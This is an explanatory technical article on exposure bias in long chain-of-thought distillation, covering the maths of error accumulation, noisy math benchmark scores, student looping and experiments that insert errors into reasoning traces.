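# Exposure bias and error cascades in long chain-of-thought distillation, and how on-policy correction is meant to help

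## What is exposure bias in a model trained on another model's reasoning?

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a language model is trained and how it is used. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text that someone else wrote. In use, it predicts the next word of its own text, and if that text already contains a mistake, the model continues from the mistake. Researchers in machine translation and image captioning ran into the problem about a decade ago. It returned in 2025, when developers began training small reasoning models on the long written solutions of much larger ones.

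Training a model on another model's reasoning is a form of distillation. A strong model, the teacher, works through a large collection of problems and writes out its full reasoning. Each written solution, including the final answer, is called a trace. A smaller model, the student, then trains on the traces. The student is far cheaper to run, and developers hope it will reason almost as well as the teacher.

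### Writing one token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the problem plus everything written so far. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the prefix for the next step. Researchers call this autoregressive generation.

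Let x be the problem, y a trace of L tokens, yₜ the token at position t, and hₜ the prefix just before it. The probability that the student S writes the whole trace is the product of its probabilities for the single tokens:

S(y | x) = S(y₁ | h₁) × S(y₂ | h₂) × … × S(y_L | h_L)

Every factor depends on the whole prefix. Change one token near the start, and all the later probabilities can change with it.

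### From matching the teacher to predicting its next token

Ideally the student would give every possible trace the same probability as the teacher T does. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ_y T(y | x) × [log T(y | x) − log S(y | x)]

The sum runs over every trace that could follow the problem. "Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities do the weighting, so a trace counts heavily if the teacher would often write it; the reverse KL weights by the student's probabilities. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, show how this quantity turns into an ordinary training loss. The term with log T depends only on the teacher. Nothing the student learns can change it, so it drops out:

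−Σ_y T(y | x) × log S(y | x)

The number of possible traces grows exponentially with their length, and nobody can compute such a sum. The practical shortcut is to take one trace ŷ that the teacher actually produced and treat it as though the teacher would write nothing else. A single term survives, and the product rule above splits it into tokens:

−log S(ŷ | x) = −Σₜ log S(ŷₜ | ĥₜ)

Here ĥₜ is the prefix taken from the teacher's trace. This is the standard next-token loss, and minimising it on a fixed set of texts is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's solutions is therefore an approximate form of sequence-level distillation.

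Kim and Rush (2016) introduced this approximation for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They used a search procedure to find a single translation to which the teacher gave high probability. The students trained well even though that translation carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in one language pair and 2.3% in another. Recent work on reasoning mostly draws traces at random instead. Kim and Rush mention in a footnote that, averaged over many random draws, the one-trace loss equals the full sum. With only one or a few traces per problem, the estimate is noisy. Yan and colleagues point out that, as a side effect, when the teacher happens to draw a token to which it gave low probability, SFT raises the student's probability for that token, even if the student's probability was already too high.

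### A dropped sign

In the loss above, every prefix comes from the teacher's trace, whatever the student would have written. This is called teacher forcing. The term is older than distillation, and "teacher" originally meant the training text. In SFT on a teacher model's traces, the teacher model wrote that text, so both meanings apply.

An invented problem shows what follows from it. Solve 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1. The teacher writes:

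1. Subtract 5 from both sides: −2(x − 3) = −4.
2. Expand the bracket: −2x + 6 = −4.
3. Subtract 6 from both sides: −2x = −10.
4. Divide by −2: x = 5.

Suppose that at step 2 the student gives most of its probability to "2x" and little to the minus sign. In training, the loss at that token is high, and the update raises the probability of the minus sign. Step 3 then continues from the teacher's correct line, −2x + 6 = −4. When the student generates its own solution, it writes 2x + 6 = −4, and step 3 continues from that line instead. The student subtracts 6 correctly to get 2x = −10 and divides correctly, but its answer, x = −5, is wrong because of the missing minus sign at step 2.

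The student in this example at least continues competently. But a prefix unlike anything in the training data can also make further errors more likely, and each of those makes the next prefix even less like the training data. An error cascade is a run of errors set off by an early error in this way.

The same mismatch shows up in the formulas. By the product rule, the forward KL over whole traces equals a sum of next-token gaps, averaged over prefixes that the teacher writes:

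Σₜ E_T [ KL( T(· | hₜ) ‖ S(· | hₜ) ) ]

In use, the relevant measure is the same gap averaged over prefixes that the student writes, with E_S in place of E_T. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) define the loss at generation time this way in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, and show that teacher forcing amounts to behavior cloning, the name in robotics and control for supervised training on an expert's recorded actions. If the student reproduced the teacher perfectly, the two averages would be equal and there would be no exposure bias. A student with a fraction of the teacher's size and a limited set of traces will not match the teacher perfectly, and small next-token gaps on the teacher's prefixes do not guarantee small gaps on the student's own.

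Long traces offer some protection against exposure bias because reasoning models often stop and rework an earlier step, whereas a short textbook solution contains no mistakes to recover from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its reasoning model of that name, includes a solution in which an intermediate model breaks off halfway through an equation and starts to re-evaluate it. A student trained on such text gets some practice in recovering from errors, but these are the teacher's errors, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student may well make different ones.

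Off-policy distillation, such as SFT on teacher traces, trains the student on prefixes that the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation trains the student on prefixes that it wrote itself, while the teacher scores each next token. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) presents on-policy distillation as the usual answer to exposure bias.

### From image captions to long reasoning

Two groups described the problem in 2015, both working with recurrent neural networks, then the standard models for generating text. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to caption images, parse sentences and transcribe speech. They warned that an early mistake can grow quickly because it feeds into the next step and may put the network in a state that training never covered. A few months later, Ranzato,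 Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the problem exposure bias. Both groups proposed including the model's own words in the training prefixes.

Researchers disagreed about how much exposure bias mattered, and Arora and colleagues describe some papers confirming an effect and others questioning it. Ranzato and colleagues had in mind sentences of roughly 10 to 30 words, which leave little room for errors to accumulate. Arora and colleagues tested longer text by having the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, continue passages to a length of at most 512 tokens. They found that accumulated error grew faster than linearly with length. However, they measured error against a second GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same text, as a stand-in for good writing, so the result may or may not carry over to correctness in mathematics.

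Then the texts became much longer. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six student models of between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters alongside its 671-billion-parameter model. It made the students by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 samples, using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some 600,000 of the samples were reasoning solutions. DeepSeek had drawn several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones. On AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's traces, scored 47.0%. Yan and colleagues list fourteen open projects that adopted the approach.

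These students write longer outputs than researchers had to consider in 2015. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged about 18,600 tokens per competition problem. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, treat error cascades as a particular danger of long reasoning. Still, the DeepSeek students show that models trained purely off-policy can solve most of the problems in a difficult competition despite any exposure bias.

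### The tests and their scores

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from three sets of mathematics problems. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition problems from an older and larger collection. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year, split between two versions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026*, a packaged version for testing models, can mark answers by comparing numbers. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is another contest for strong high-school students, with problem sets of similar size. *USA* (2026), a paper on on-policy distillation for language agents, uses all 33 problems of a set from February 2026. Researchers prefer new editions because a model's training data may already contain the old problems with their answers.

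Because a model samples its tokens at random, it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right. Evaluators estimate it by letting the model try each problem k times and averaging the results, so avg@8, the average accuracy over eight attempts, is an estimate of pass@1. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right. A problem that the model solves on a quarter of its attempts contributes 25% to pass@1 but about 90% to pass@8. Some papers also take a majority vote among many answers. The choice of score makes a large difference in DeepSeek's results for its own student models.

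| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | MATH-500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 |
| Student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 |
| Student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 |

The 7-billion-parameter student gets a typical AIME problem right only a little more than half the time, yet its most common answer is correct on 83.3% of the problems. It can often find a correct line of reasoning but often fails to follow it. An error cascade would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary luck in searching for a solution to a hard problem, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish them.

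These tests no longer separate the strongest models. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, has stopped running AIME on new releases because scores have saturated. The top model on its *AIME* leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, scores 98.13%. *MathArena* (2025), which tested models on newly held competitions, had already placed the best of them above the top 1% of human contestants. Its successor, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), replaced the competition sets with questions from new research papers, and the best score on those rose from just under 20% to 80.6% within a year.

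For small models, AIME and HMMT still have plenty of room to show whether one way of training beats another, because scores vary widely. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged about 35% over three years of AIME and one HMMT set, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B-Think averaged about 63%. The 4-billion-parameter student of Yan and colleagues scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. MATH-500 has less room to show such differences, since the weakest and strongest DeepSeek students are only 10.6 points apart on it, compared with 43.7 on AIME 2024.

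AIME scores are coarse because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points from run to run. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. When they re-tested several 1.5-billion-parameter models whose makers had reported progress over DeepSeek's student of that size, the gains fell within the original student's random variation. Pass@8 is no steadier. On HMMT, the small Qwen3 model scored 46.7%, 33.3% and 50.0% under three seeds, with nothing else changed.

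More runs average out the luck of sampling, but the 30 problems stay the same, and a different year's problems can suit a given model better or worse. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows large differences between years in a test on AIME exams going back to 1983. Hardware also adds noise. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on five computing clusters, its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 6%. The number of attempts per problem can matter too. For the same student, Hugging Face reports 51.3% on AIME 2024 on its *OpenR1 Distill 7B* page, where DeepSeek had reported 55.5%, and notes that DeepSeek estimated pass@1 from 4 to 64 responses per problem. Many of the improvements claimed in distillation papers are about this size or smaller. For instance, Yan and colleagues sampled more varied traces from the teacher and gained 1.4 points on AIME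 2024, which is less than half of one problem, and 4.2 on AIME 2025, which is a little more than one.

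## How far can small errors grow over a long solution?

Benchmark scores cannot distinguish an error cascade from bad luck, but mathematics can bound the damage a cascade could do. The classical bound comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the penalty a learner incurs beyond the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length. That growth looks alarming for a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, but whether it applies to a competition problem depends on what is penalized.

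### The quadratic bound

Suppose for simplicity that the teacher always writes the same token after a given prefix. Suppose also that, on prefixes from the teacher's traces, the trained student picks a different token with a small average probability ε. Each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every token that differs from what the teacher would have written after the same prefix.

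1. The student stays on the teacher's path until it first writes a different token. Up to that moment its prefix is one that the teacher would also have written, so the error rate from training applies. The chance that the first deviation comes at step t is therefore at most the error rate at step t.
2. After the deviation, the prefix is new to the student. Training put no limit on its errors there, so in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. The total cost is then at most L − t + 1.
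3. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding up over all steps, with the same ε at each step, gives ε × L(L + 1)/2, or roughly half of L²ε.

The total can be twice as large if the errors fall mostly on the first few tokens, because an early deviation leaves more steps to go wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the general result with J for the expected total cost:

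J(S) ≤ J(T) + L²ε

Suppose the student deviates with probability ε = 0.00001 at each token, an average of one deviation per 100,000 tokens. In a trace of L tokens, the chance of at least one deviation is 1 − (1 − ε)^L, and the expected number of tokens the student writes after its first deviation is L − [1 − (1 − ε)^L]/ε.

| Trace length L | Chance of a deviation | Expected tokens after a deviation | L²ε |
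|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 484 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 25.9% | 4,082 | 9,000 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens makes a deviation almost ten times as likely and leaves about ten times as much text to write after one, so the expected number of exposed tokens rises almost a hundredfold. The 10,000-token traces average 484 exposed tokens, but more than 90% of them contain no deviation, and the rest have about 5,100 exposed tokens each.

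The square is not just the product of a pessimistic proof, since some problems really do reach it. Ross and colleagues describe one by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. The dropped minus sign from the previous section offers a way to picture it. Imagine a long derivation in which every line must copy the sign of the line above, and a student that flips the sign with probability ε per line. Given the correct previous line, the student is wrong only a fraction ε of the time. When it works from its own lines, a single flip makes every later line wrong until a second flip happens to cancel the first. The expected number of wrong lines is

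L/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(L+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

This is Kääriäinen's formula. For 10,000 lines and the same ε as before, it gives 468, slightly below the 484 in the table because a second flip occasionally undoes the first.

Ross and Bagnell's example has a total cost of (1 − εL) × J(T) + L²ε. The student matches the teacher with probability 1 − εL and otherwise incurs the maximum cost at every step. A student that makes all its errors on the first token would produce this result. Its error rate of εL on that token averages to ε per token over all L tokens, and an error there can affect the whole trace.

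Arora and colleagues applied the argument to language models. They place the student's regret, its extra cost compared with the model it imitates, between Lε and L²ε. At the lower end errors do not accumulate, and at the upper end they accumulate as fast as the classical argument permits. The upper end is more a guide than a theorem here, because the classical proof needs costs between 0 and 1, and their cost per token is a logarithm of a probability ratio, which can exceed 1. The near-quadratic growth they measured on GPT-2 is in a cost summed over tokens.

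### One answer, one penalty

In every example so far, the student's loss keeps growing after it goes wrong. That is reasonable for a car that has left the road, or for a story in which each garbled sentence makes the text worse. But a competition like AIME grades only the final answer, a single whole number, so a trace that goes wrong at token 200 loses one problem, the same as one that goes wrong at token 9,000. The second factor of L in the classical argument came from adding up the loss over all the steps after the deviation. That factor disappears if those steps together can cause at most one wrong answer.

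The precise version uses the total variation distance between the teacher's traces and the student's:

TV(T, S) = ½ × Σ_y |T(y | x) − S(y | x)|

The total variation between teacher and student, TV(T, S), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of traces, so it lies between 0 and 1. Because the traces that end in the correct answer form one such set, the student's accuracy on a problem can fall short of the teacher's by at most TV(T, S). Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) add in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that this limit is exact in the worst case, because the largest possible gap between the models' average scores, among all ways of scoring a trace between 0 and 1, equals the total variation.

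It remains to bound the total variation by the errors on single tokens. A lemma in *CLARE* (2023), a paper on inferring rewards from recorded behaviour, covers a sequence in two parts. The distance between two models on the whole sequence is at most their distance on the first part plus their average distance on the second part given the first. The average runs over first parts that one of the two models wrote. Using the teacher's first parts and applying the lemma one token at a time gives

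TV(T, S) ≤ Σₜ E_T [ TV( T(· | hₜ), S(· | hₜ) ) ] ≤ Lε

Here ε is the average next-token distance on teacher-written prefixes. If the teacher always writes the same token after a given prefix, ε is the chance that the student writes a different one, as before.

Another way to see why the inequality holds is to suppose that the teacher and the student write side by side, with their random draws linked so that they choose different tokens from the same prefix as rarely as possible. The probability that they choose different tokens is then the next-token distance. Until they first differ, they share a prefix that the teacher wrote, so the error rate from training applies. They split with probability at most ε per step on average, and so with probability at most Lε over the whole trace. If they never split, they give the same answer. If they do, the student may recover or make errors for the next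 5,000 tokens, but in either case it loses at most one correct answer.

With ε at 0.00001, the student's accuracy is therefore at most 10 points below the teacher's for 10,000-token traces, and at most 30 points below for 30,000-token traces. This bound grows in proportion to length, not to its square. It is the best general bound possible from ε alone, apart from a small correction when Lε is large. If every deviation ruins the answer and the teacher is always right, the gap equals the chance of a deviation, which is 9.5% at 10,000 tokens.

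Total variation can also be used to check a stronger claim in recent work by Wang and colleagues, who introduce MOTAB, a training method in which the teacher steps in when the student's trace strays too far. An appendix to their paper contains a theorem on why off-policy distillation fails. Under the same assumption as above, an average next-step distance of at most ε on the teacher's prefixes, the theorem gives a worst-case total variation between whole traces that grows as L². That worst-case rate cannot be right, because the same assumption already keeps the total variation to at most Lε.

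The difference arises early in the proof. Wang and colleagues start from the same token-by-token sum, but they average over prefixes that the student wrote. The resulting inequality is also valid, but its terms are much harder to bound because training does not control the error on the student's own prefixes. Wang and colleagues argue that after an early mistake each term can rise to its maximum of 1, so the sum can grow like L²ε. But the sum is only an upper bound on the total variation, and averaging over the teacher's prefixes gives a much lower one. For 10,000 steps and ε = 0.00001, L²ε is 1,000, whereas the total variation can never exceed 1 by definition and is at most 0.1 by the chain rule.

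As an upper bound, L²ε is true but looser than necessary. The problem is more serious later in the appendix, where Wang and colleagues use the same expression as a lower bound in a theorem that mixing teacher-written and student-written prefixes only trades one bias for another, which weakens that argument. MOTAB's test results do not depend on either theorem. Long traces are still a concern, though a milder one, because Lε also grows with L.

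### Longer traces are also more training data

The bounds so far treat ε as fixed, but in practice it depends on training, and a longer trace gives the student more tokens to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) took this into account in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and found that, under certain assumptions, length need not matter.

The analysis starts from the product rule, which makes the SFT loss on a trace the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the whole trace. Training on n traces is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the model that makes the data most probable, with each trace as a single observation. How well n observations identify the right model depends on n and the number of candidate models, not on the length of each observation.

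Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result in a form that applies directly to a right-or-wrong answer. Let Π be the set of candidate models and |Π| the number of them. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training traces,

teacher's accuracy − student's accuracy ≤ √( 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n )

The bound does not depend on the trace length L, so it is the same for traces of 100 tokens and traces of 30,000. With a million candidate models, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 training traces, the student falls at most about 18 points short of the teacher. With 10,000 traces, it falls at most about 6 points short.

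This is consistent with the linear bound because ε can shrink as solutions get longer. A student that uses the same parameters at every position gets nL training tokens from n traces. If its error per token falls roughly in proportion to 1/(nL), then Lε falls in proportion to 1/n, regardless of length. Foster and colleagues prove a rate of this kind for a deterministic teacher, which always makes the same choice in the same situation. A teacher that samples its tokens at random gives the slower square-root rate in the formula above. Even when each step is scored separately, they find that the guarantee for a deterministic teacher worsens only linearly with length, rather than quadratically as in the classical bound.

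Each assumption matters for distillation:

- **Realizability.** Some candidate must reproduce the teacher exactly. For a student with 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 671 billion, this is a great deal to ask, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that length can return to the guarantee when it fails.
- **Log loss, properly minimised.** The theorem concerns the candidate that fits the traces best. SFT uses the right loss, but a real training run may stop short of the best fit.
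- **Shared parameters.** If a separate model handled each position, log |Π| would grow in proportion to L and the length would come back. Language models do share their parameters across positions. The longer task may still require more complicated behaviour, however, and then a student needs a larger set of candidates to learn it.
- **Bounded total reward.** The whole trace can earn at most a fixed amount, such as one point for a correct answer.

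The bound is useful for how it scales, but not for its numerical values on real models. A network with 1.5 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has so many possible settings that log |Π| is about 17 billion. For DeepSeek's 600,000 reasoning samples, the right-hand side is about 235, but an accuracy gap cannot exceed 1. Large networks usually learn from far less data than this count suggests, and the theorem does not explain why.

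Foster and colleagues also trained students on an expert's recorded episodes of varying length in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari game. The students' shortfall against the expert did not grow with episode length, in line with the theory. The other tests were a toy driving task and a language task in which a model completes strings of brackets so that each opening bracket has its match. The language task is the closest to distillation, since the model writes one token at a time and a single wrong bracket can spoil the string. But a small network can represent the simple rule for matching brackets, and it is much less clear that a small student can represent everything a large reasoning model does. The experiments therefore support the theorem without showing that its assumptions hold for long mathematical reasoning.

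### Mistakes that a model can repair

The linear bound also has a practical weakness, because ε includes harmless differences. Writing "thus" where the teacher would write "so" counts as a deviation, just as dropping a sign does. A student that differs from its teacher on one token in a thousand will almost certainly deviate somewhere in a 10,000-token solution. Lε is then 10, which gives no information about accuracy. The student may still solve nearly every problem the teacher solves, because accuracy depends on how much harm each deviation does.

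A popular argument ignores this. If each token independently has probability e of taking the solution irreversibly off course, a trace of L tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^L, which shrinks exponentially with length. When e is 1 in 10,000, 37% of 10,000-token traces stay on course, but only 5% of 30,000-token traces do. Rohatgi and colleagues cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that compounding errors are a fundamental limitation of models that write one token at a time.

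The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but errors in mathematics are often neither. When errors cluster on some problems, many more solutions can succeed than the formula predicts. For example, if a solution has 100 reasoning steps (counting steps instead of tokens) and each step has a 2% chance of a fatal error, the formula predicts that 13% of solutions succeed. But the student could also average 2% by never erring on the easy half of the problems and erring on 4% of steps on the hard half. It would then solve all of the easy half and about 2% of the hard half, or 51% overall.

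Permanence matters even more, because a reasoning model can go back and check. In the equation from the previous section, the student's dropped sign led to x = −5. Substituting that into 5 − 2(x − 3) gives 21 instead of 1, so a simple check exposes the mistake. Suppose that a student on course goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that a student off course notices and repairs the damage with probability r. After many steps, the chance that it is on course settles near

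r / (e + r)

For e = 2% and r = 20%, the chance of being on course is 91% after both 100 and 300 steps. Under the independent-error formula, it is 13% after 100 steps and 0.2% after 300. The two-state model is optimistic, though, because it gives the student a new chance to notice its mistake at every step. A real student may overlook the same mistake each time it reads the line, or even become more likely to make new ones. If r is as low as 2%, the chance of being on course drops to about 50%. If r = 0, every error is permanent and the independent-error formula applies again.

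Imitation learning has a formal counterpart to this idea, recoverability, which measures how far one bad step can be repaired. Ross and colleagues define a number u as the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Their result is

J(S) ≤ J(T) + uLε

where ε now measures the student's errors on prefixes that the student itself wrote.

The proof compares traces in which the student writes the first t tokens and the teacher finishes. The teacher writes the whole trace when t is 0, and the student does when t is L. Moving the handover one token later matters only if the student's choice at that token differs from the teacher's, and then it adds at most u to the total error. Summing over the L moves gives uLε. In the worst case u can be as large as L, which makes the bound quadratic again. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is a small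 constant and the bound is linear.

When only the final answer is scored, the harm a token does is the amount by which it lowers the teacher's chance of finishing correctly. Writing "thus" for "so" barely changes that chance. A dropped sign may lower it only a little if the teacher would probably catch the error, but a lot if the teacher would build on it. The proof also works with the average drop at the student's deviations in place of the largest one. If the student deviates on one token in a thousand of its own 10,000-token traces, and a deviation lowers the teacher's chance of success by one percentage point on average, the total loss is at most 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Counting deviations alone gave a bound of 10 for the same student, which is uninformative because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

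There is recent evidence that a strong teacher can recover from quite bad positions, but it comes from agent tasks, in which a model acts in an environment over many turns, and not from written mathematics. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) selected late points in an untrained student's episodes where the student disagreed most with the teacher, and where compounding error should have done the most damage. When the teacher took over at these points, it still finished tasks, and in every environment it did better than the student did from the same points. The paper concludes that compounding error is an incomplete explanation of what goes wrong when agents train on their own episodes.

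However, a capable teacher does not make the student capable of the same repairs. The bound with u requires a low error rate on the student's own prefixes, but SFT on teacher traces controls only the error rate on the teacher's prefixes. Methods such as DAgger target the error rate on the student's prefixes by collecting the expert's choices in situations the student reached. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that a student reasoning model trained only on the teacher's trajectories gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. In the two-state picture, such a student could match the teacher's low e but have a far lower r.

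## Do distilled students actually go off course on hard math problems?

The theory doesn't specify how often a student goes wrong on its own prefixes or how often it recovers. Measuring this directly requires checking every line of traces that can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so researchers have mostly used substitutes, such as the length of an answer or the probability the teacher gives it. By these measures, distilled students do depart from their teachers, and the gap is larger in longer traces. It is much less certain that early mistakes cause the gap.

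### Answers that run too long

Yan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 50,000 teacher solutions, then had it solve the same problems, stopping each answer at 1.5 times the length of the teacher's solution. The longer the teacher's solution, the more often the student hit the limit. When they repeated the test with a more fully trained student, about 15,000 of 50,000 answers hit it. They conclude that training on longer teacher prefixes makes exposure bias worse.

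The test only detects overlong answers, so it catches a student that reaches the right answer slowly and misses one that reaches a wrong answer quickly. Long teacher solutions also tend to belong to hard problems, where a weaker model may need more attempts under any training method. A model's solutions to the same problem usually vary in length, so even the teacher would sometimes exceed the limit on a second try. Running the teacher through the same test would show how much of the 30% is ordinary variation.

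The student's competition scores suggest that many long answers end well. The student that hit the limit on 30% of its training problems had trained only on teacher-written traces, and it scored 87.7% on AIME 2024 and 83.0% on AIME 2025 with up to 102,400 tokens per answer. Exposure bias therefore cannot have lowered its AIME 2024 score by more than 12.3 points, or fewer than four problems. A final training stage that included student-written prefixes added 0.8 points.

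A student with less training data does much worse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model on solutions from the same teacher, but used only 800 problems with five solutions each, and the model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. The two groups' tests may differ in other ways, but a gap of this size fits the earlier analysis, in which the error per token falls as the number of traces grows.

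Some overlong answers are loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, with its teacher, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ-32B, on AIME 2024 and 2025. It counted an answer as looping if the same passage appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, when a model always writes its most probable token, the student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. The student looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. Higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random, removed most of the loops, but the student's answers remained much longer than the teacher's.

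One of the student's loops clearly shows a trace going off course. The problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student correctly splits the condition into divisibility by 2 and by 11, but then makes a mistake with the rule for 11 and reaches a contradiction. It starts again several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time. In the two-state model of the previous section, its repair probability r is close to zero, even though it detects that something is wrong.

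A student can start looping without exposure bias. Pipis and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The student has learned that a new step should come next, but not which of five candidates is correct. The training loss then pushes it to give each candidate 14%, while restating the fact keeps its full 30%. A student that always picks the most probable option will restate the fact, and may do so again at the next similar point. It would make this error even when continuing the teacher's own text. The student's own text matters afterwards, because each time a model repeats a passage, it becomes more likely to repeat it again.

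### Drift away from the teacher

Wang and colleagues looked at individual tokens instead of length. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter student on solutions from one of two teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, then compared its next-token probabilities after its own prefixes with those after teacher-written prefixes. The KL divergence between the two grew steadily with length. Even on the teacher's traces, the student gave the teacher's tokens clearly lower probabilities than the teacher did, so part of the gap between the models is not due to exposure bias.

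The growth in divergence with length need not reflect errors. After 5,000 tokens, one solution may be halfway through a substitution while the other is checking a special case, so different next tokens are appropriate. Two correct solutions from a single strong model would also diverge. The natural control is the same curve for pairs of independent teacher solutions, and exposure bias would appear as divergence above that curve.

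Wang and colleagues also recorded where drift begins. They divided the student's trace into steps and scored each step by the geometric mean of the probabilities the teacher assigned to its tokens. They then flagged the first step that scored below a threshold, which was lower where the teacher was unsure what came next. The flagged steps cluster at low step numbers, but their positions as a fraction of trace length are spread almost evenly. This is possible because a step midway through a short trace still has a low step number.

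The even spread of flags is weak evidence for or against error cascades, because the procedure stops at the first deviation it flags and doesn't record later errors. If the chance of a first deviation is small and roughly the same at every step, the flags will be spread evenly whether or not the student would have recovered.

The procedure then searches backwards for the root of the problem, which it takes to be the step where the teacher's score dropped most sharply. Wang and colleagues found that the root lay more than one step before the flag in "a substantial proportion" of cases at every threshold they tried. They see this as evidence that errors surface late, as when a false premise produces a contradiction two steps later. That is plausible, but scores go up and down throughout a trace, and the sharpest drop among many steps will often be an early one by chance.

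A mathematically correct sentence can also get a low score. In one of the paper's worked examples, the student must find the minimum of x² − 2x for x between −2 and a. It correctly places the lowest point of the curve at x = 1 and then writes that it needs to determine whether a is at least 1. The teacher's score for that sentence is 0.41, below the threshold of 0.48, so the procedure flags it. But the sentence is correct, and the teacher's replacement goes on to distinguish the same cases.

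### Planting an error and watching what happens

Researchers can test the effect of an error more directly by planting one in a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. Recovery ranges from nearly complete to almost none, depending largely on what they plant.

Models usually recover from a single bad step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took 600 competition problems that all their models had solved and edited each model's own trace at points between 10% and 90% of the way through. They added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters or unrelated text, or reworded the reasoning without changing its content. Each model then finished the solution eight times, and a problem counted as recovered if at least five answers were right. Most models recovered on nearly every problem. DeepSeek's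 1.5-billion-parameter student did worst, and early edits generally did more damage than late ones.

Next, von Recum and colleagues let one model continue another model's trace after an edit 30% of the way through. The table shows the percentage of problems recovered.

| Model that wrote the trace | 1.5-billion student continues | 8-billion student continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion student | 65.3 | 90.8 |
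| 8-billion student | 67.5 | 94.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.1 | 93.8 |

The smallest student did about as well continuing its own text as continuing text from much stronger models. If its main difficulty were its own unfamiliar prefixes, a better prefix should have helped more. However, the student had already solved all of these problems once, so its own prefixes were good. Some of its failures may also come from random sampling rather than the edits.

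Recovering from an error takes extra text. After a false fact, the 1.5-billion-parameter student's reasoning was on average 66% longer than its original, compared with 15% for the 7-billion-parameter student. A student that makes a slip and repairs it could therefore exceed 1.5 times the teacher's length, which would count as a deviation under Yan and colleagues' test.

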